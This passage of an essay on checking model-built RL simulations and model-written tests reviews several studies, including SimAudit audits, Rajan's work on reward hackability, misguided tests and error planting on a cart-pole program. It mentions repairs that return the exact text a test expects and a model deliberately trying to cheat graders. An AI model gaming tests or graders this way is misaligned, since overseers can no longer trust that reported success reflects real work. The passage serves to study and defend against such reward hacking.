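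$$f = \frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{\frac{1.84\,g}{R}\tanh\frac{1.84\,h}{R}},$$

which gives 3.3 Hz when both $R$ and $h$ are 4 cm. The formula contains gravity but not density, so liquid of the wrong density would pass. The load check can catch that mistake, because the pressure at the bottom depends on density.

Air trapped in the bottle makes the simulated wine glug, and the bottle's emptying rate matches a measurement on a real bottle. The match is good evidence if the agent predicted the rate from the physics, but much weaker if it tuned the parameters to produce that rate. The 12 checks are also limited because the agent that wrote the physics chose them.

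The report includes 12 constructed states that the success check must reject. These can expose false acceptances. The tester also needs correct pours that the check must accept, to expose false rejections such as the one from the sphere mistake.

### What the auditors found

The audits caught serious mistakes. In the welding simulation, the physics engine moved a loose bracket, but the heat model and the picture kept a copy of the bracket at its starting position, so the robot could weld a bracket that was no longer there. In a cooking simulation, most of the sauce in a tilted pan leaked through the pan's steel wall.

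The robustness auditor found a real defect in about three quarters of the simulations. In the football simulation, pushing the ball into the turf launched the ball at high speed. In the cooking simulation, lowering a bowl past the edge of the counter left the sauce floating at counter height. The building agent repaired these defects and replayed the auditor's actions to confirm that each repair worked.

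The task auditors often found several problems in one success check. A check for scanning barcodes gave an untouched shelf a higher score than a partly scanned one, because most of its conditions tested only that nothing had gone wrong. A football check counted goals just inside the post as misses. A check for sticking on labels rejected good work if the object had moved more than 50 mm, a limit not stated in the task.

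These faults are concrete, and many would have distorted training. They show that a model can find mistakes in code that another copy of it wrote, at least when it both reads and runs the code.

### What the auditors missed

Aggarwal and Welleck attribute the realism of the simulations to the audits, but their results on simulation quality don't include a comparison with simulations built without audits, so the size of the effect is unknown. The results also don't include the number of issues found in each round or an estimate of how many faults the auditors miss.

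One reported kind of miss involved colliders, the invisible shapes that are supposed to stop objects from moving through each other. Some passed the audits and appeared in the pictures but had no physical effect. The agents' shared memory now includes the rule that a component exists only once a physical test has shown it acting on another body.

A blind comparison provides some evidence of the simulations' quality. For each simulation, AI agents searched the web for earlier simulators of the same interaction and selected the strongest. A judge then compared the two, and the new simulations won 80 per cent of the comparisons on appearance and 76 per cent on physics. However, the judge was again Claude Opus 5.5, and a simulation can be better than an earlier one and still contain silent errors.

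GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 failed all 25 test tasks, and Opus, which did best, earned no reward on 16 of them. The tasks may be very hard, or their success checks may reject correct work. A complete solution would settle this, but assisted demonstrations don't, because they need not reach the end of the task. For two tasks with a gift box, control programs that could read the simulator's state succeeded from 96.7 per cent of 2,048 starting states, so those tasks are possible and their checks accept at least one way of doing them.

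Repeated audits are less informative when one model fills every role. Let $q_i$ be the chance that a fresh auditor catches fault $i$. After three rounds, the expected share of faults that remain is the average of $(1-q_i)^3$. If $q_i$ is 0.5 for every fault, that share is 12.5 per cent. If the model instead always catches half of the faults and never catches the other half, a single audit still catches half, but 50 per cent remain after three rounds because the second and third find nothing new.

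Aggarwal and Welleck report that auditors typically found physics errors in the first round. That could mean few errors were left, or that later auditors missed the same kinds of errors as earlier ones. The shared memory may make such misses more likely, because a wrong lesson in it would reach both the building agent and its auditors.

### Tests that reject correct code

Auditors that run code need tests, and a model can get those wrong too. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often this happens. In its environments, a model repairs a bug in a real Python project, and its reward depends on whether the repaired code passes the task's tests. Each task comes with a known correct repair.

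Some of the existing tests accept wrong repairs. One such repair, for example, returned the exact text that the test expected, whatever the input. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, to write additional tests that would reject such repairs, and ran each new test on the correct repair first. Of the 111 new tests, 40 accepted the correct repair, 65 rejected it, and 6 crashed or didn't run. The 65 are 62 per cent of the 105 tests that gave a clear result.

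Rajan examined six faulty tests from a related run and found ordinary mistakes. One passed the same argument to a function twice. Another checked that a function decoded special characters, when the function is meant to encode them.

The 62 per cent figure probably overstates how often a model's first attempt is wrong. The tests covered only 11 tasks, and the model tried again after each failure, so one difficult case could add several failures to the count. A mix-up of files also meant that most of the repairs the tests were supposed to reject were not the ones Rajan had verified as wrong. If one of these was correct, no test could reject it and still accept the known correct repair.

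Neither the mix-up nor a second fault in Rajan's pipeline raised an error. In the second fault, a script applied the parts of a repair that fitted, dropped the rest, and ran the tests anyway.

Rajan also had a model read each new test and judge whether it would reject the wrong repair. The model answered yes 92 times, and running the code could check 61 of those answers. Of these, 31 were correct. In 14 cases the test failed on the correct repair, and in the other 16 it passed on both repairs. In one run, the model's answers implied that 7 of 8 faulty tasks were now sound, but running the tests confirmed only 1.

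Reviewers can also disagree when they have more evidence. In another part of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 separately judged 169 repairs that gave a different answer from the correct one on a case described in the task. Opus called 60 of them wrong. Sonnet called 56 of those wrong, along with 32 others. No person labelled the cases, so it isn't known which model was more accurate. The same caution applies to models that review pictures, like the one in SimAudit, although two people examined every confirmed defect in that work.

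### Tests that copy the mistake

A model that writes a test for the cart-pole code with error B (a pole twice the right length) might take the expected acceleration from that code. The faulty program would then pass the test, and a correct program would fail it.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) measured how often this happens in ordinary software. They used 318 functions from 17 Java projects, with a buggy and a fixed version of each function. They had eleven models, mostly from 2025, write tests, and ran every test on both versions. They call a test misguided if it passes on the buggy version and fails on the fixed one, and effective if it does the opposite.

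| What the model saw | Misguided tests (%) | Effective tests (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed code | 0.46 | 8.51 |
| Buggy code | 3.84 | 2.98 |
| Buggy code, with an instruction to look for bugs first | 3.85 | 3.06 |
| Buggy code and a description of it | 3.80 | 3.17 |
| The description only | 2.69 | 4.50 |
| The description only, written after a search for bugs | 1.91 | 4.98 |
| Neither code nor description | 1.62 | 2.52 |

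All the percentages are low because most tests use inputs for which the buggy and fixed code give the same output. But a model that saw the buggy code wrote about eight times as many misguided tests as one that saw the fixed code, and about a third as many effective ones.

While the model could see the code, telling it to look for bugs made almost no difference, and adding a description of what the code should do helped little. Replacing the code with the description did help, even though the same model had written that description from the buggy code. Hiding the code without providing a description led to fewer misguided tests but also fewer effective ones, because the model had to guess what the code should do.

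A description of code can repeat a bug in the code. Two people read all the descriptions that two of the models wrote after a search for bugs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's descriptions repeated the bug in 48 of 318 cases. Half of those 48 led to at least one misguided test, compared with 7 per cent of the other 270. An environment's specification usually exists before its code, so a tester can avoid this source of error by using the original specification.

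Repair loops made the problem worse. Zhao and colleagues returned error messages to the models so that they could revise tests that didn't run. After three rounds, models working from buggy code had each gained, on average, about 18 effective tests and 32 misguided ones. Models working from descriptions instead of code gained 36 effective tests and 18 misguided ones.

Better models alone may not solve this. The models that wrote the most effective tests from fixed code tended to write the most misguided tests from buggy code. A model that accurately infers what a program does can also write tests that treat its bugs as correct behavior.

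### Sixty-nine per cent against seventeen

One comparison appears much more favourable to model-written tests. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests written by Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 20 of 29 real bugs in Python projects (69 per cent), while human-written tests caught 5 (17 per cent). A test counted as catching a bug if it failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one.

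The two sets of tests had different purposes. Gemini had a description of the bug and the exact changes that fixed it, while people had written their more general tests before the bug or without reference to it. Vathana and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say the model's advantage disappears without the extra information. The comparison therefore doesn't show that models are better than people at finding unknown bugs.

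The human baseline apparently leaves out the tests used to select the bugs. Vathana and colleagues included a bug only if the project already had at least one failing test for it. If those tests had counted, human-written tests should have caught nearly all 29 bugs.

The result is still useful once someone has found a mistake. Given the correction to error B, from 1.0 to 0.5, a model can probably write a test that will catch the error if it returns. But even with the correction available, Gemini's tests missed 9 of the 29 bugs.

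Across the study's wider set of 52 tasks, the human tests executed 85 per cent of the lines of code and Gemini's executed 88 per cent. This small difference in coverage is weak evidence of which tests catch bugs. In the cart-pole sketch, a single call to `step` executes every line of the function, and it returns without raising an exception when any of the four errors is present.

### How to separate the author from the tester

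These three studies concern ordinary software and mostly older models, so their percentages can't be used to predict how often a current model would write a bad physics test. Physics tests can also fail in ways that most of these tests can't, for example because a tolerance is too tight. But every test contains an expected answer, and a model that derives this answer from faulty code can make the same mistake in a simulator as in a Java library.

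The evidence supports a procedure with four parts:

1. One agent writes the tests from the specification, without seeing the code. The experts who wrote PhysCodeBench's assertions worked in this way.
2. Someone runs every test on a case with a known correct answer, and rejects any test that fails, crashes or doesn't run.
3. Someone plants known errors in the program and counts how many the tests catch.
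4. A reviewer who didn't write the code decides what to do about each disagreement, using the specification and the measured values instead of the author's explanation.

The Farama Foundation's cart-pole program is a convenient example of correct code on which to try a test. A new environment may have no such program, but a tester can still calculate a few answers by hand, or run a success check on a finished scene that a person has inspected. These cases only show that a test accepts correct behaviour in the situations they cover. A test that always passes would accept them too, which a tester can detect by planting errors in the code and seeing whether the test fails.

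Separating what the author and the tester see seems to matter more than using different models. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, hiding the code helped even though the same model wrote the description and the tests. When Song and colleagues had a different model write the physics contracts for MOOSE, the scores hardly changed. A second model might still catch mistakes that the first consistently overlooks, but none of these studies compares auditors from different developers on environment code.

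### Planting errors in the cart-pole

The table shows the results of two sets of three tests, run on the correct cart-pole program and on the versions with errors A (reversed gravity), B (a pole twice the right length), C (an angle limit in the wrong units) and D (the time limit reported as termination). The acceleration test averages a left push and a right push, with a tolerance of 1 per cent.

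| Test | Correct | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten steps return finite numbers | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Energy is constant, by a formula copied from the program | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| The episode ends at step 500 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| A pole at 5° accelerates at 1.37 rad/s² away from upright | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass |
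| A pole at 13° sets `terminated` | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| An upright pole at step 500 sets only `truncated` | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |

The tests in the upper half catch none of the four planted errors, and those in the lower half catch all four. All six tests pass on the correct program, so running them on that program couldn't have revealed the difference.

The score of four out of four is misleading, however, because whoever wrote the last three tests already knew the errors. That gives them the same advantage as Gemini had in Vathana and colleagues' comparison. A fairer measure needs errors chosen by someone who hasn't seen the tests. Here are four more, all of which get past the entire table:

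| New error | Why the tests miss it | A test that catches it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each push is 5 N instead of 10 N | averaging the two pushes cancels the force | one push from rest adds 0.2 kg m/s of momentum |
| `x > 2.4` without `abs` | no test puts the cart near the end of the track | a cart at −2.41 m sets `terminated` |
| No reward on the step that terminates the episode | no test reads the reward | a pole at 13° still earns 1 |
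| Positions change according to the new velocities | no test checks how positions change | each new position is the old one plus 0.02 times the old velocity |

The score is now four out of eight, and the missed errors show which tests to add. Once the tester has added those tests, the next measurement needs new errors to give a fair score.

A small number of planted errors gives a poor estimate of the catch rate, even when the errors are chosen fairly. By the same arithmetic as for a clean sample of episodes, catching four out of four supports a catch rate of only at least 47 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and supporting a rate of at least 90 per cent requires catching 29 out of 29. These figures also assume that the planted errors resemble the real ones, but a model that plants errors may choose the mistakes that another copy of it finds easiest to recognise.

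The same method can evaluate an auditor that reads code. The tester gives it faulty and correct programs in random order, without saying how many are faulty, and records both the errors it finds and its false alarms. The false alarms matter because an auditor that reported a fault in every program would catch every planted error without distinguishing faulty programs from correct ones.

Planted errors can also give a rough estimate of how many real faults remain. If auditors catch 6 of 8 planted errors, their catch rate is about 75 per cent. If they also find 9 real faults, the program probably had about $9/0.75 = 12$ real faults, of which about 3 remain. The estimate is too low if the real faults are harder to find than the planted ones.

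A tester can test a success check by giving it wrong results instead of wrong code. Rajan took the correct outputs for 40 scientific computing tasks and corrupted them in 780 ways, such as by rescaling the numbers, shuffling rows or replacing values with NaN. The automatic graders for 5 of the tasks accepted results that they should have rejected. One grader checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks when other entries were NaN.

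A model that tried to cheat the graders had finished four of those five tasks without finding any of these weaknesses. Rajan's explanation is that an attacker looks for shortcuts, while spoiled outputs reveal loose tolerances and unchecked values. For the wine task, one could start with a correct pour, then move the glass, add a spill or remove 20 mL, and see whether the success check still passes.

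Aggarwal and Welleck could test their auditors this way by putting the leaking pan and the misplaced bracket back into otherwise finished simulations. They could then measure how often fresh auditors, without the shared memory, report them. Auditors have already caught both faults once, so this would be a fairly easy test. The colliders with no physical effect would be a harder one, because they have already passed an audit.
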